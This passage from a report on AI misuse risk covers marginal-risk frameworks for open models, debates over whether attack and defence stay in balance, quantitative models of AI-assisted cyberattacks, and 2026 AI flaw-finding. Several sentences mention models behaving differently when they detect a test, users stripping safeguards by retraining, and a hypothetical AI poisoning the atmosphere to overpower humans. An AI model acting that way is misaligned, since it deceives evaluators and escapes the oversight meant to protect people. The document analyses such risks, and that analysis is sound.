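4. Give evidence of what open models add to the risk, given those defences.
5. Work out how hard it would be to defend against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against this list and found six incomplete. They said that none of the six showed by itself that open models had increased the risk, though they didn't say the studies were wrong. They thought some of the disagreement about open models came from researchers covering different steps and making different assumptions.

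Kapoor and colleagues then worked through two cases. They judged the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low. Attackers and defenders had both used such tools for years, and Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that criminals had managed to use open models this way.

"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" judged the marginal risk considerable for fake sexual images of real people. People had already made such images with Photoshop, and a single Telegram bot had produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women. But open models let people without any skill make them of a particular person, sometimes on a phone, and nobody can recall a model once others have copies. The cost-reduction argument works well here because making the image is most of the work, the skill required was holding people back, and the available defences are weak. The first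 of these assumptions is false for propaganda, because making it was never most of the work.

Kapoor and colleagues based their low rating for software flaws on the stated assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that the balance wouldn't change dramatically as models improved. Models have improved enormously since February 2024, so the rating is out of date. But because the assumptions were written down, readers can see which ones to check again, which they couldn't do from a bare statement that "open models add little".

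The framework spread quickly. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting at Columbia University, summarised its six steps within months. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) uses the comparison with existing models to decide how much scrutiny a release needs, and reserves the most intensive testing for open models that exceed the best closed ones. It also says that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with what is already available.

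Its main criticism is that a comparison made on release day can't establish how much harm will follow. Users may later find ways around a model's safeguards or remove them by further training, and some models now behave differently when they detect a test. The paper therefore recommends deciding in advance what should trigger a new comparison.

Using the previous model as the baseline for each new one can also hide a cumulative increase in risk. Ten releases that each add 5 per cent to the risk would all look negligible, but together they would add 63 per cent. Comparing every release with a fixed date avoids this, but it doesn't show what difference a developer's own decision makes. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged that their framework also doesn't weigh risks against the benefits of openness and can't cover threats that nobody has thought of yet.

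### Cheaper lawyers

AI could make legal work cheaper, but it isn't obvious whether that work is harmful. In *Will AI Lawyers Make Swords or Shields?* (2025), O'Keefe sees good reason to think law may be one of the easiest professions to automate. Whether that would be good for justice depends on who uses the AI lawyers.

Cheaper legal work can help a defendant who couldn't otherwise afford a lawyer, but it can also increase the number of prosecutions. The defendant has only one case to answer, while a prosecutor's office can choose to pursue more cases as the work gets cheaper. Prosecutors already use AI to search police body-camera video, which now features in over 80 per cent of criminal cases, according to R Street Institute's *Due Processing*. The institute is hopeful about this, since faster work could also reduce the time people spend in jail awaiting trial. More prosecutions may be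 good too, if the people charged are guilty and the laws are sensible, but we can't determine from the cost-reduction argument whether they will be good or bad.

Lower costs can also make more civil cases worth filing. A landlord who would gain $900 by evicting a tenant has no financial reason to file if the case costs $1,000. If AI cuts the cost to $300, that landlord has a reason to file, and so does every other landlord in the same position. Tenants can use AI too, but they have to find out about the case in time, understand what to do and appear in court. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders warn in *Rewiring Democracy*, an extract from their 2025 book published in The Preamble, that AI lawyering could concentrate power among those who can afford the best systems. They favor discouraging a wave of AI-initiated lawsuits and evictions, and funding public defenders.

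Cheaper legal work may not make legal outcomes cheaper. *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* (Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) identifies three bottlenecks: rules about who may practise law, competition between opposing sides, and the need for human involvement. If AI halves the cost of a legal document and both sides respond by filing twice as many, each side spends as much as before and the judge has twice as much to read.

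## Does history show that attack and defence stay in balance?

In *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes* (2023), the essayist Maxwell Tabarrok uses three records to argue that attackers and defenders have ended up roughly where they started after every technological revolution so far. Similarly, if opposing lawyers both get AI, they may file more documents without either side gaining an advantage.

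Computing power has become about ten million times cheaper since the 1970s, yet viruses and ransomware still threaten only a small part of the internet economy, and no major country has gained a decisive advantage. Someone in the 1970s who learned that terrorists would one day carry more computing power than IBM had ever produced might have expected hackers to overrun everything. The cost of sequencing a human genome has fallen about a millionfold without any noticeable change in biological attacks. War deaths per head have fluctuated since 1400 with almost no long-run trend. The rate was about the same in 1640, when people fought with swords and horses, as in 1940, when they fought with tanks and aircraft.

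Tabarrok concludes that the burden of proof is on anyone who expects AI to upset the balance. AI could still transform society, as the industrial revolution did, but Tabarrok doesn't expect it to let small terrorist groups destroy countries. Tabarrok accepts that the balance might fail once technology passes some threshold, or that AI might be unlike any earlier technology, but wants strong evidence before believing either.

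Tabarrok tentatively suggests that the balance has stayed stable because every attacker must also defend. An invading army has to hold the territory it captures, and hackers have to secure their own computers. A technology that makes attacking easier therefore both helps and threatens everyone, and may leave the balance of power unchanged.

This is a better argument than "defenders get AI too", because Tabarrok looked at what happened in the past.

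### Is there really no trend?

The war figures come from a catalogue by the political scientist Peter Brecke. Our World in Data's *Global death rate in violent political conflicts over the long run* (2023) warns that the catalogue is incomplete, particularly for the distant past and places outside Europe. Where Brecke found no death estimate for a conflict, the yearly series counts 32 deaths, the minimum for inclusion. These gaps probably make the past look more peaceful than it was, so they are more likely to hide a fall in deaths than a rise.

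The rate also varied widely, despite having no trend. Business Insider's *This insane chart shows how violence has spiked* gives approximate rates of 150 deaths per 100,000 people in the Thirty Years' War, 90 in the First World War, 200 in the Second and 2 in the year 2000. Tabarrok's graph makes this hundredfold range look smaller because it uses a logarithmic scale, on which equal steps multiply the rate by the same amount.

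Statisticians disagree about whether the pattern of war has changed. Cirillo and Taleb's *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015) studied 565 conflicts since AD 1 and found no particular trend over the last 500 years, which supports Tabarrok. But Fagan, Knight and colleagues' *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths* (2019) found that the pattern of deaths shifted around the 1830s, 1910, 1950 and 1994. *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020) found no decline in raw war sizes, but some evidence of a decline from 1947 onwards using a different measure of size.

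Very large wars are too rare to show whether attack and defence stay in balance. Cirillo and Taleb found that wars killing at least five million people came 93 years apart on average, with gaps that varied enormously. They used this to argue against the idea that war has declined since 1945, but it also weakens Tabarrok's argument. If a weapon introduced 70 years ago had doubled the rate of such wars, we would expect about 1.5 of them since then instead of 0.75, and nobody could tell from the record whether the rate had doubled.

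### Do war deaths measure the balance?

In *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"*, Cullen O'Keefe objects that deaths are the wrong measure of the balance, because a shift in either direction can raise or lower the number of deaths. Easier attacks should bring more wars, but strong defences can make wars longer and deadlier, as they did in the First World War. The same death rate can therefore occur under very different balances.

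Ben Stewart, commenting on Tabarrok's essay, listed technologies that seem to have shifted the balance. Castles helped defenders until cannon could knock them down, machine guns and barbed wire helped defenders again, and then tanks helped attackers. O'Keefe suggests looking at territory instead of deaths. Russia, Canada, China and the United States control about 30 per cent of the world's land, whereas the four largest political units of 100,000 years ago surely controlled far less than 1 per cent. That could mean conquest has become easier, though better roads and administration also make a large territory easier to govern.

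O'Keefe and Stewart are right that Tabarrok's title doesn't follow from the graph. But whatever new weapons did to the balance between attack and defence, they didn't push war deaths per head steadily up or down. Stewart largely accepts this weaker claim, which is more useful than the title's claim to someone asking about AI's net effect on risk.

### What people choose to put at risk

Losses can also stay stable while the balance between attack and defence shifts greatly, because people decide what to expose to attack. In the Second World War, governments assembled teams of brilliant people to break codes such as Enigma, and it was unclear who would win. By 2023 anyone could download free encryption software that apparently no government could break directly. One commenter argued that online commerce depends on this huge gain for defenders. Without it, people would have put far less of value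 online, and hackers might still have taken only a small share of what was there.

Suppose one internet carries $10 trillion of business a year and another carries $1 trillion because people don't trust it. If each loses 1 per cent to crime, they look equally secure by that measure, although people in the second have given up $9 trillion of business. A good measure should also include what people give up and what they spend on protection. Tabarrok reports that the US military's cybersecurity budget grew by about 4 per cent a year from 1980 to 2020 and reads this as keeping pace with the growth of the online economy, but the budget still rose nearly fivefold.

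This objection seriously weakens the evidence from computing, but it doesn't suggest that AI will favour attackers, because the hidden shift in this example favoured defenders.

The biological record has a similar weakness. There may have been few attacks only because few people have both wanted to carry one out and been able to. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage in biosecurity, despite the small number of attacks. The falling price of DNA sequencing is also a poor test, because reading DNA is only a small part of making a weapon. For much of the period, sequencing was so expensive that even a tenfold fall in price left it unaffordable for almost everyone, so no theory would lead us to expect attacks as a result.

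### Attackers with nothing to defend

Tabarrok's explanation fits states and criminal gangs, which have something to lose. Wei Dai, another commenter, pointed out that it doesn't fit the example that opens Tabarrok's essay, a deranged person who wants to destroy the world with a biological weapon, since that person isn't defending anything. David Manheim concluded that if the need to defend has kept things stable, we should worry more about biological weapons, because their users may not have that need.

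O'Keefe makes the same point about AI. An AI that poisoned the atmosphere would threaten every human, but wouldn't threaten itself much if it no longer needed people to maintain its machines. It might also keep its weapons secret, or build ones that humans couldn't operate. This is a sound reply to Tabarrok's explanation, though it assumes the AI has power stations and factories that run without human workers.

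Even between states, an unchanged balance of power doesn't guarantee peace. Suppose two equal states must each spend $3 to overcome every $1 of the other's defences, and a new weapon cuts this to $1.50 for both. The balance of power between them is the same, but attacking is now cheaper. *You Don't Understand the Offense-Defense Balance, Pt 1* (2026) multiplies the two states' ratios of attack spending to defence spending to judge whether the pair has more reason to attack or to defend. Here the product falls from 9 to 2.25, which means defence still has an advantage, but a much smaller one.

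### How fast do defenders adapt?

Tabarrok gave a stronger explanation in a later essay, *A Theory of Equilibrium in the Offense-Defense Balance* (2024). It compares alarm about new weapons with predictions in the 2000s that dwindling oil supplies would wreck the economy. Oil prices reached a record in 2008, but high prices led people to find new sources and substitutes. If oil rises to $200 a barrel, a plastics manufacturer can switch to vegetable oil at $150, which limits how much it has to pay.

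Likewise, long-range rifles let an assassin shoot a president from half a kilometre away. Someone who assumed nothing else would change would have predicted many more assassinations, but the Secret Service bought an armoured car and bulletproof glass to protect presidents. If $10,000 worth of drones could destroy a $10 billion aircraft carrier, the navy would buy any effective defence that cost less than the carrier. Tabarrok therefore treats the usual forecasts, which assume defences stay the same, as upper limits on the harm.

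The argument that defenders adapt corrects a common mistake in forecasts of harm, which is to hold the victims' behaviour fixed. Ransomware victims, for example, changed theirs in 2025. But adaptation limits the harm only if an effective defence exists and people can afford it. The cost of the defence is also part of the harm, so a navy that spends $9 billion to protect a $10 billion carrier is only slightly better off than if it had lost the ship.

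Defenders also have to adapt in time. O'Keefe argues that a temporary advantage is enough for a permanent conquest, and history has many examples of states that conquered or wiped out weaker societies. Those societies did not benefit if the balance later recovered. The commenter johnburidan made a similar point about the Mongols, whose advances in logistics gave them a lead of about 60 years.

AI could make delays matter more. For example, if attackers need 30 days to turn a newly announced software flaw into a working attack, a hospital that installs the fix in 5 days is safe. If AI cuts the attackers' time to 1 day, the same hospital is exposed for 4 days. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) warns that organisations may also adopt AI defences too late. A commenter on *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* doubts that even a disaster would prompt a quick response, because Covid-19 did not end risky virus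 research or lead to massive investment in fast defences.

Tabarrok's reasoning works well for attacks that people can survive and learn from, since a delay means lost money and lives but leaves survivors who can adapt. It is much less reassuring about an attack that needs to succeed only once.

### The deadliest wars

O'Keefe's last objection is that the worst wars have been getting deadlier even though the average shows no trend. The graph has no year above 100 deaths per 100,000 people before 1600, but several after. Someone worried about human extinction should care more about the peaks than the average.

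A commenter replied that wars may have come to involve more countries at once, rather than becoming more destructive for each country. The English Civil War killed perhaps 4.5 per cent of the population but barely affected the global death rate, whereas the world wars involved much of the planet at once. This explanation of the trend is plausible but not reassuring, because a war that spreads everywhere is more likely to cause a global catastrophe.

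The trend also depends on starting in 1400. Cirillo and Taleb's data include China's Three Kingdoms wars of the second and third centuries, which killed about 19 per cent of the world's population, compared with about 3 per cent for the Second World War. Ancient death tolls are very uncertain, because census totals may have fallen partly because fewer officials were left to count people. Still, O'Keefe's rising peaks are only weak evidence of a long-run trend.

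Cirillo and Taleb give a better reason to worry about the worst cases. A few enormous wars account for such a large share of all casualties that an average of past wars is likely to be too low, because the largest possible wars haven't happened. Adjusting for this roughly doubled their estimate of the average size of a large war.

### Can survivors trust the record?

A commenter on Tabarrok's essay objected that it is circular to use past survival as evidence of stability, because nobody could look back on a history that ended in human extinction. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argued more generally in *Anthropic Shadow* that estimates based on past frequencies systematically understate the risk of events that would have left no observers. Their examples included asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes.

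Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that this is a mistake. A Martian who would have existed whatever happened on Earth, and who saw that humanity had survived for a long time, would conclude that fatal disasters there were rare. Humans have the same facts and should draw the same conclusion. Although they couldn't have observed their own extinction, their survival is still more likely if the risk is low. Philosophers dispute some of the argument's assumptions, as Thomas acknowledges, but it is persuasive.

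The more serious problem is that the relevant record is short. If war had carried a 1 per cent risk of extinction each year, humanity would have had only a 0.2 per cent chance of surviving from 1400 to 2000, so its survival is strong evidence that the risk was lower. But people have had nuclear weapons for only 81 years, and the chance of surviving that long at the same annual risk is 44 per cent. Survival in the nuclear era is therefore only weak evidence that the risk has been below 1 per cent a year.

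The pseudonymous writer Gwern added that fewer than ten states have ever been able to consider building the most extreme nuclear weapons, such as bombs designed to leave long-lasting radioactive contamination. These weapons seem technically feasible, but a sane government has no use for them. The lack of deaths from them therefore doesn't show that they would be harmless if someone wanted to use them.

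### When can a record shift the burden of proof?

A historical record puts the burden of proof on people who expect change only if it measures the thing in dispute. Its cases must also resemble the new one in whatever kept the outcome stable, and they must include conditions as extreme as the ones people are worried about.

A forecast of next year's ransomware payments comes close to meeting these conditions. Past figures measure the payments directly, most of the gangs and victims are similar from one year to the next, and attackers' tools have improved moderately before. Someone who predicts a tenfold rise should have to explain why. Tabarrok's records are a much weaker guide to what a lone biological attacker might do, because most cases involve people with something to defend, and none involves an attacker with the abilities that advanced AI might provide.

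There may be no suitable historical record for a conflict between humans and AI. *AI Offense-Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* acknowledges that, without historical examples, the debate relies on extrapolation, analogies and thought experiments. Tabarrok compares such a conflict to wars among humans, where people usually survived and adapted, while O'Keefe compares it to the conquest of weaker societies, and another commenter to invasive species and new pathogens. These reference classes lead to opposite forecasts, and counting more cases within each won't show which one fits AI. Choosing one requires claims about what an AI would need, what it could do and how quickly humans could respond, and those claims are the beginning of a causal model.

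Rejecting Tabarrok's record leaves the question open. Someone who predicts that AI will let a small group destroy a country still has to explain how the group would do it and why nobody would stop them.

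## How is a step-by-step model of AI risk built?

A modeler turns an explanation of how someone would use AI to do harm into a quantitative model by assigning a number to each step. Nuclear engineers have used this method since the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which broke a reactor disaster into smaller failures and estimated the chance of each. AI companies mostly test whether a system has a dangerous capability and add safeguards if it does, without estimating how much harm would follow. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, notes that few published models explain how AI's hacking abilities might cause harm.

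Two papers from December 2025 attempt to build such a model for cyberattacks. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) sets out a six-step method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) applies it to nine kinds of attack. Largely the same team at the research organisation SaferAI wrote both.

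### Scenarios, factors and a baseline

A single model of all cybercrime would have to average hobbyists together with spy agencies, so the team began by choosing narrower scenarios. They combined lists of attackers, targets and methods into 560 possibilities. They then removed near-duplicates and unrealistic combinations, such as hobbyists attacking well-guarded defence sites, and settled on nine scenarios with help from four cybersecurity experts. These were invoice fraud by amateurs, data theft with bought passwords, the sale of access to networks, attacks that overload a website, ransomware against small and against large companies, sabotage of small and of large electricity companies, and espionage by a leading state.

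The team also kept only scenarios in which they expected AI to help attackers, so finding that AI raises the harm in most of the nine would be weak evidence about cyberattacks in general.

For each scenario, they split the expected harm into four factors:

expected harm per year = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

As in the simpler equation for ransomware losses, AI can change one factor without changing the others.

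The chance of success has to be split further because an attack has several stages. Murray and colleagues took the stages from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue that sorts what attackers do into 14 categories, and kept only those where failure would ruin the attack. Suppose a gang has a 50 per cent chance of *initial access* (getting into the network), 40 per cent for *privilege escalation* (gaining an administrator's rights), 50 per cent for lateral movement and 50 per cent for *impact* (doing the damage). Each figure assumes that the earlier stages worked, so the whole attack succeeds 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 5 per cent of the time. If the gang can try two independent routes through a stage, it fails at that stage only when both routes fail, so routes with chances of 30 and 20 per cent give a combined chance of 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 44 per cent.

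Splitting a model into more steps makes each question easier to think about and shows which stage is the bottleneck. But an expert may know roughly how often state hackers get into a network without knowing how they do it. Asking about each possible route discards that knowledge and will miss some routes. Murray and colleagues therefore stopped splitting a step when they thought an expert could estimate it, or when they had data on its outcome but not on how attackers achieved it.

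The team next estimated every factor for a world in which attackers get no useful help from AI, using incident reports, police and industry figures, and case studies, mostly from the previous two or three years. These data are incomplete because criminals rarely announce failed attacks and victims often don't disclose successful ones. An expert reviewed each baseline. To test whether such a review would catch mistakes, the team gave one reviewer 12 probabilities, including three they had falsified along with the reasons for them. The reviewer objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test was small, involved only one reviewer, and can't show that the other nine probabilities were right.

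### Turning test scores into estimates

To estimate what AI adds, the team needed a measure of how capable an AI is. They looked at two dozen tests of hacking ability and chose two. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench uses real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. The team ranked the tasks in each test by difficulty so that they could describe an AI by the hardest task it could solve.

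Real AI systems don't fit such a ranking neatly. The best agent on BountyBench had solved five tasks, which ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st out of 47, counting from the easiest. These ranks add up to 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and adding 15 would exceed 113, so the team treated the agent as able to solve only the 14 easiest tasks. The agent had solved just two of those 14, along with three much harder tasks.

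No data connect a score on these tests to the number of ransomware gangs or the size of a ransom, so the team used *expert elicitation*, the collection of estimates from specialists by a fixed procedure. They invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to work on the scenario of ransomware against small companies. The team asked them what value each factor would take if a given task were the hardest the attackers' AI could solve. Experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay in between. An answer might be 30 attempts a year, between 20 and 60, with 80 per cent confidence. They answered alone, discussed their reasons as a group, and then answered again. Each expert gave 50 such answers per round, one for each of ten factors at each of five levels of difficulty.

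The discussion may have been more useful than the numbers, because someone who disagrees with the final estimate can look at the experts' claims and see which ones they reject. Some experts argued that AI wouldn't remove the main barrier to entering the ransomware business, which is getting an established group to accept you as a partner. One group, LockBit, had asked newcomers for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others replied that newcomers might manage without a partner. Several experts also pointed out that gangs already base their ransom demands on what a company can afford, which leaves AI little to improve.

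Repeating this for all nine scenarios would have taken too much of the experts' time. For the other eight, the team asked an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to estimate what AI can do, answering as each of five invented specialists. Most of the findings rest on these estimates, which one human expert checked for implausible values.

### The arithmetic

Suppose the estimates for one scenario came out like this. The figures are invented.

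| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 10 | 12 | 1.2 |
| Attempts per group each year | 20 | 30 | 1.5 |
| Chance of success | 5% | 6% | 1.2 |
| Damage per success | $1 million | $1 million | 1 |
| Expected harm each year | $10 million | $21.6 million | 2.16 |

Three modest changes have more than doubled the harm. Changing only the attempts would have raised it to $15 million, while changing only the number of groups, or only the chance of success, would have raised it to $12 million. Those separate rises add up to $9 million, but the total rise is $11.6 million because each factor magnifies the effect of the others. To divide the whole rise among the three factors, Murray and colleagues use logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. Attempts grew by a factor of 1.5 and harm by a factor of 2.16. The logarithm of 1.5 is about 53 per cent of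 the logarithm of 2.16, so the extra attempts account for about 53 per cent of the rise. The extra groups and the better success rate account for about 24 per cent each.

Multiplying single numbers like this ignores two things. The factors may depend on one another, and nobody knows their exact values.

### Joining the estimates in a Bayesian network

A *Bayesian network* is a diagram of uncertain quantities joined by arrows, together with the probabilities of each quantity given the values of the quantities that point to it. Suppose a gang is equally likely to have a strong AI or a weak one, and its attack has two stages that must both succeed. Each stage succeeds 80 per cent of the time with the strong AI and 20 per cent with the weak one. The whole attack therefore succeeds 64 per cent of the time with the strong AI and 4 per cent with the weak one, which averages to 34 per cent. An observer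 who doesn't know which AI the gang has would give each stage a 50 per cent chance, but multiplying these gives 25 per cent, which is too low because both stages depend on the same AI.

The network gets this right because it has an arrow from the AI to each stage. It also lets the observer reason backwards from outcomes to causes. If the first stage succeeds, the probability that the gang has the strong AI rises from 50 to 80 per cent, and the probability that the second stage will succeed rises from 50 to 68 per cent. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop of 22 experts, lists two main advantages of Bayesian networks for AI risk: they make dependencies explicit, and they can take in new evidence. However, large networks need heavy computation and many numbers that experts find hard to estimate well.

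In the cyberattack models, arrows run from the test scores to the factors they inform. When a user sets the scores to match a particular AI, the estimates that depend on them change. The networks are simpler than they could be. Experts estimated each stage on the assumption that the previous one had succeeded, which is enough to calculate the chance that the whole attack works but not to reason backwards from a later stage to an earlier one. The networks also have no arrow from the chance of success to the number of attackers, even though a more profitable crime would presumably attract more criminals. The team left out such links because each would have required more estimates.

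To account for uncertainty in the values, the team used *Monte Carlo simulation*, which repeats a calculation many times with randomly drawn inputs. They turned each expert's answers about each factor into a curve showing how likely that expert considered each value. For each draw, a computer picked an expert at random, drew a value for every factor from that expert's curves, and multiplied the values. One draw might give 11 groups × 25 attempts × 4 per cent × $0.8 million = $8.8 million, and another might give 14 × 45 × 9 per cent × $1.5 million = $85 million. Thousands of draws give a range of results instead of a single figure. Using one expert per draw keeps related estimates together, since someone who expects many new gangs may also expect each gang to attack more often.

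### What came out

Expected harm was higher with October 2025 AI than without AI in seven of the nine scenarios. It rose most for amateur invoice fraud, because AI was already good at researching victims and writing personalised emails. The estimates rose much further for an AI able to solve every task in both tests. Murray and colleagues did not estimate how much AI adds to cybercrime as a whole, since the nine narrow scenarios cover only part of it.

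Expected harm fell in the other two scenarios, ransomware against large companies and espionage by a leading state. According to the simulated experts, AI tools might slow skilled attackers down or mislead them. But the team found that part of the apparent benefit came from how Claude expressed uncertainty, because it tended to give narrow, symmetrical ranges that left out rare disasters. Suppose that, without AI, an attack usually does $1 million of damage but has a 1 in 20 chance of doing $100 million. The average is about $6 million. If a simulated expert then estimates the damage with AI at between $0.5 million and $2 million, the average falls to around $1 million simply because the range leaves out the rare disaster.

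None of the four factors drove the increase in every scenario. The number of attempts per attacker, which mattered most in the invented example, was never the largest influence. Claude's explanation was that more attacks expose a gang to the police and require more infrastructure. The stages that most influenced the chance of success were initial access, privilege escalation, lateral movement, impact and *execution* (running the attacker's code), but the pattern varied a lot between scenarios, and in some AI appeared to make initial access harder.

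The team could compare Claude with the human experts only on ransomware against small companies. Claude's probabilities were within 6 per cent of the humans' on average and never more than 15 per cent away. Its estimates of quantities such as the number of gangs or the size of the damage were often lower, by as much as 70 per cent. These gaps multiply, so if two quantities are each 70 per cent lower, their product is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 times as large, an elevenfold difference. In the full model, the humans' estimate of the increase in risk could be more than ten times Claude's, even though the two agreed closely on most of the inputs.

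The human experts' results were also very spread out. Their average lay above the middle half of the simulated outcomes because a few enormous losses pulled it up, and the spread widened as the imagined AI became more capable. Some experts judged their own uncertainty better than others. Ideally, experts would give wider ranges when their guesses were further from everyone else's, but the correlation between that distance and the width of the range varied from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts. One expert gave a figure for attacks with AI that was a third of the baseline, apparently without noticing.

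### Judgements in place of data

These models look more like measurement than they are, because every figure for AI's effect is a judgement by a person or by Claude, and the arithmetic can't improve those judgements. Murray and colleagues accept this, but reply that nuclear regulators also rely on expert elicitation where they lack data. However, a reactor has known parts that fail in fairly well-understood ways, and Jackson and colleagues, who include Murray, point out that this isn't true of general-purpose AI in open-ended use.

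It might be just as accurate to ask the experts for the total damage directly. Someone estimating a total can allow for things that the equation leaves out, such as gangs rushing into a profitable crime, or companies tightening security after a bad year. The two papers don't test one approach against the other. The better argument for splitting is that, as with the ransomware payment rate, people who disagree can find the particular estimate they dispute. (Multiplying many uncertain steps also creates errors of its own.)

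### Old scores and missing attacks

Test scores go out of date quickly. GPT-4o solved 12.5 per cent of Cybench in May 2024, and by October 2025 Claude Sonnet 4.5 was solving 55 per cent of the tasks its developer ran. The "current" AI in these models is now more than a year old. The team planned for this by asking about tasks that no AI could yet solve, so a user can enter a newer system's score and get a new estimate. Once an AI solves every task, further improvements can't raise its score, so the estimated risk stops rising.

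The tests also measure the wrong skill for some factors. Neither Cybench nor BountyBench involves deceiving people, yet the scenario with the largest increase was a fraud that depends on convincing emails. That estimate may still be right, but the test scores provide little support for it.

In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) applied the same method to translate AI companies' differently worded danger thresholds into a common unit, expected harm per year. They used a more realistic indicator, a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to attack. They also added a multiplier for how easily people can access the AI. It is 1 for public access through the developer's servers and lower for restricted access, and it can be higher for an AI that anyone can download. The 2025 cyberattack models have no such multiplier because they assume that attackers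 have complete access and face no safeguards.

Even with a better indicator, an uncertain baseline makes the estimate of added harm uncertain. Anterola and colleagues started from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a 90 per cent interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. If AI added 2 per cent, the extra harm would be $10 billion on the central estimate, but would range from $2 billion to $20 billion across the interval. They describe their figures for attack volumes and success rates as illustrative.

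Attacks that don't happen yet are harder to model. If no amateur currently attacks uranium plants, the baseline is zero, and multiplying it by any uplift still gives zero. The modeller has to guess an absolute number instead, with no record to start from. It is also impossible to estimate the steps of an attack that nobody has thought of. Murray and colleagues respond that new kinds of attack probably make up a small share of the risk over the next 12 months. That may be true of an ordinary year, but a single new kind of attack could do more damage than all the familiar ones. For instance, the nine scenarios don't include self-spreading programs like WannaCry or NotPetya, which are the subject of *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*.

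The method has a similar weakness with extreme losses. Experts gave ranges for the average damage per attack, but people find it hard to account for rare catastrophes when estimating an average. Murray and colleagues think their method probably underestimates the total risk where such catastrophes matter, and they recommend modelling them separately.

### Leaving out the defenders

The models hold defences fixed while attackers get better AI. For anyone interested in the net effect, this is the most serious omission, because whether AI raises or lowers the risk depends on how much it also helps defenders. In the invented example, 12 groups make 30 attempts each, or 360 in total. With a 6 per cent chance of success, expected harm is $21.6 million, up from the original $10 million. If defenders' own AI cut that chance to 4 per cent, expected harm would be $14.4 million, still above the original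 figure. If it cut the chance to 2.5 per cent, expected harm would be $9 million, and AI would have reduced the risk. The break-even point is about 2.8 per cent. AI that helped victims recover faster could have a similar effect, since halving the damage per success would cut expected harm from $21.6 million to $10.8 million.

Murray and colleagues say they left defence out because attackers are likely to adopt AI faster than defenders. This is a heuristic argument, and it fills the largest gap in a model meant to replace such arguments. It may well be right, particularly for small companies. But adopting AI slowly is different from never adopting it, and a delay of six months would have very different consequences from one of five years. As the team says, defensive effects would be easy to add to the models, but estimating them would mean asking experts to predict how thousands of organisations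 will behave.

The results are therefore estimates of what AI adds to attacks when nobody responds. Fixed defences and unrestricted access to AI push the estimates up, while the missing scenarios, the neglected catastrophes and Claude's low figures push them down. Nobody knows which errors are larger, so the estimates can't be treated as an upper limit.

### What the models are for

The team advises against basing decisions on the exact figures but thinks the models are already useful for comparisons, such as finding which stage of an attack a security team should concentrate on or which factor most needs a better test. Later versions might help developers decide whether to release a system and help regulators set limits in terms of expected harm. Comparisons are a more modest use, but they can still mislead, because Claude's narrow ranges exaggerated the fall in expected harm in two scenarios.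 Human experts worked on the ransomware scenario, so the comparison between its stages deserves more trust than a ranking of all nine scenarios.

Murray and colleagues also argue that numerical forecasts are useful because they can turn out to be wrong. A forecast that AI will cause a tenfold increase in attacks rules out far more outcomes than a forecast that AI will "significantly" increase them. One of their ransomware models predicts that once AI can solve all of BountyBench, each gang will carry out many more attacks that both steal and lock a victim's data. They expect the increase to be large enough for firms that track cybercrime to see, but warn that it would be hard to attribute to AI because AI's abilities and the crime figures are changing at the same time. If the increase never came, the experts may have overestimated how much AI helps attackers, or defenders may have improved.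 Deciding between these explanations would require estimates of defence, which the team left out.

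## What did AI do to cyberattack risk in 2026?

The cyberattack models of December 2025 held defences fixed while attackers got better AI. In 2026 both sides got better AI, and there are now figures for several of the steps each side has to complete. To profit from a software flaw, an attacker has to find it, work out how to exploit it, reach a victim who runs the software, and get money or secrets from them. To prevent this, a defender has to find the flaw, report it to the software's maintainer, get a repair written, and install the repair on every machine that needs it. AI that finds flaws ten times faster speeds up only the first of these four steps for each side.

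### More flaws found

On 7 April Anthropic (2026) announced its model Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. It didn't release the model to the public. It gave access to firms such as Apple, Google and Microsoft under a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could secure their software before attackers had a similar tool.

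Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by 22 May. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an older Claude model. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) gives a later figure of at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. Anthropic thought this was an undercount because it had survey data from only some partners.

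Some of the increase may have come from spending rather than from the new model. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a June review of the public evidence, treats finding flaws and exploiting them as separate skills. Epoch combined about fifteen tests into one index to measure exploitation. Mythos Preview showed a real jump on this index, scoring about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of 3 to 13 months.

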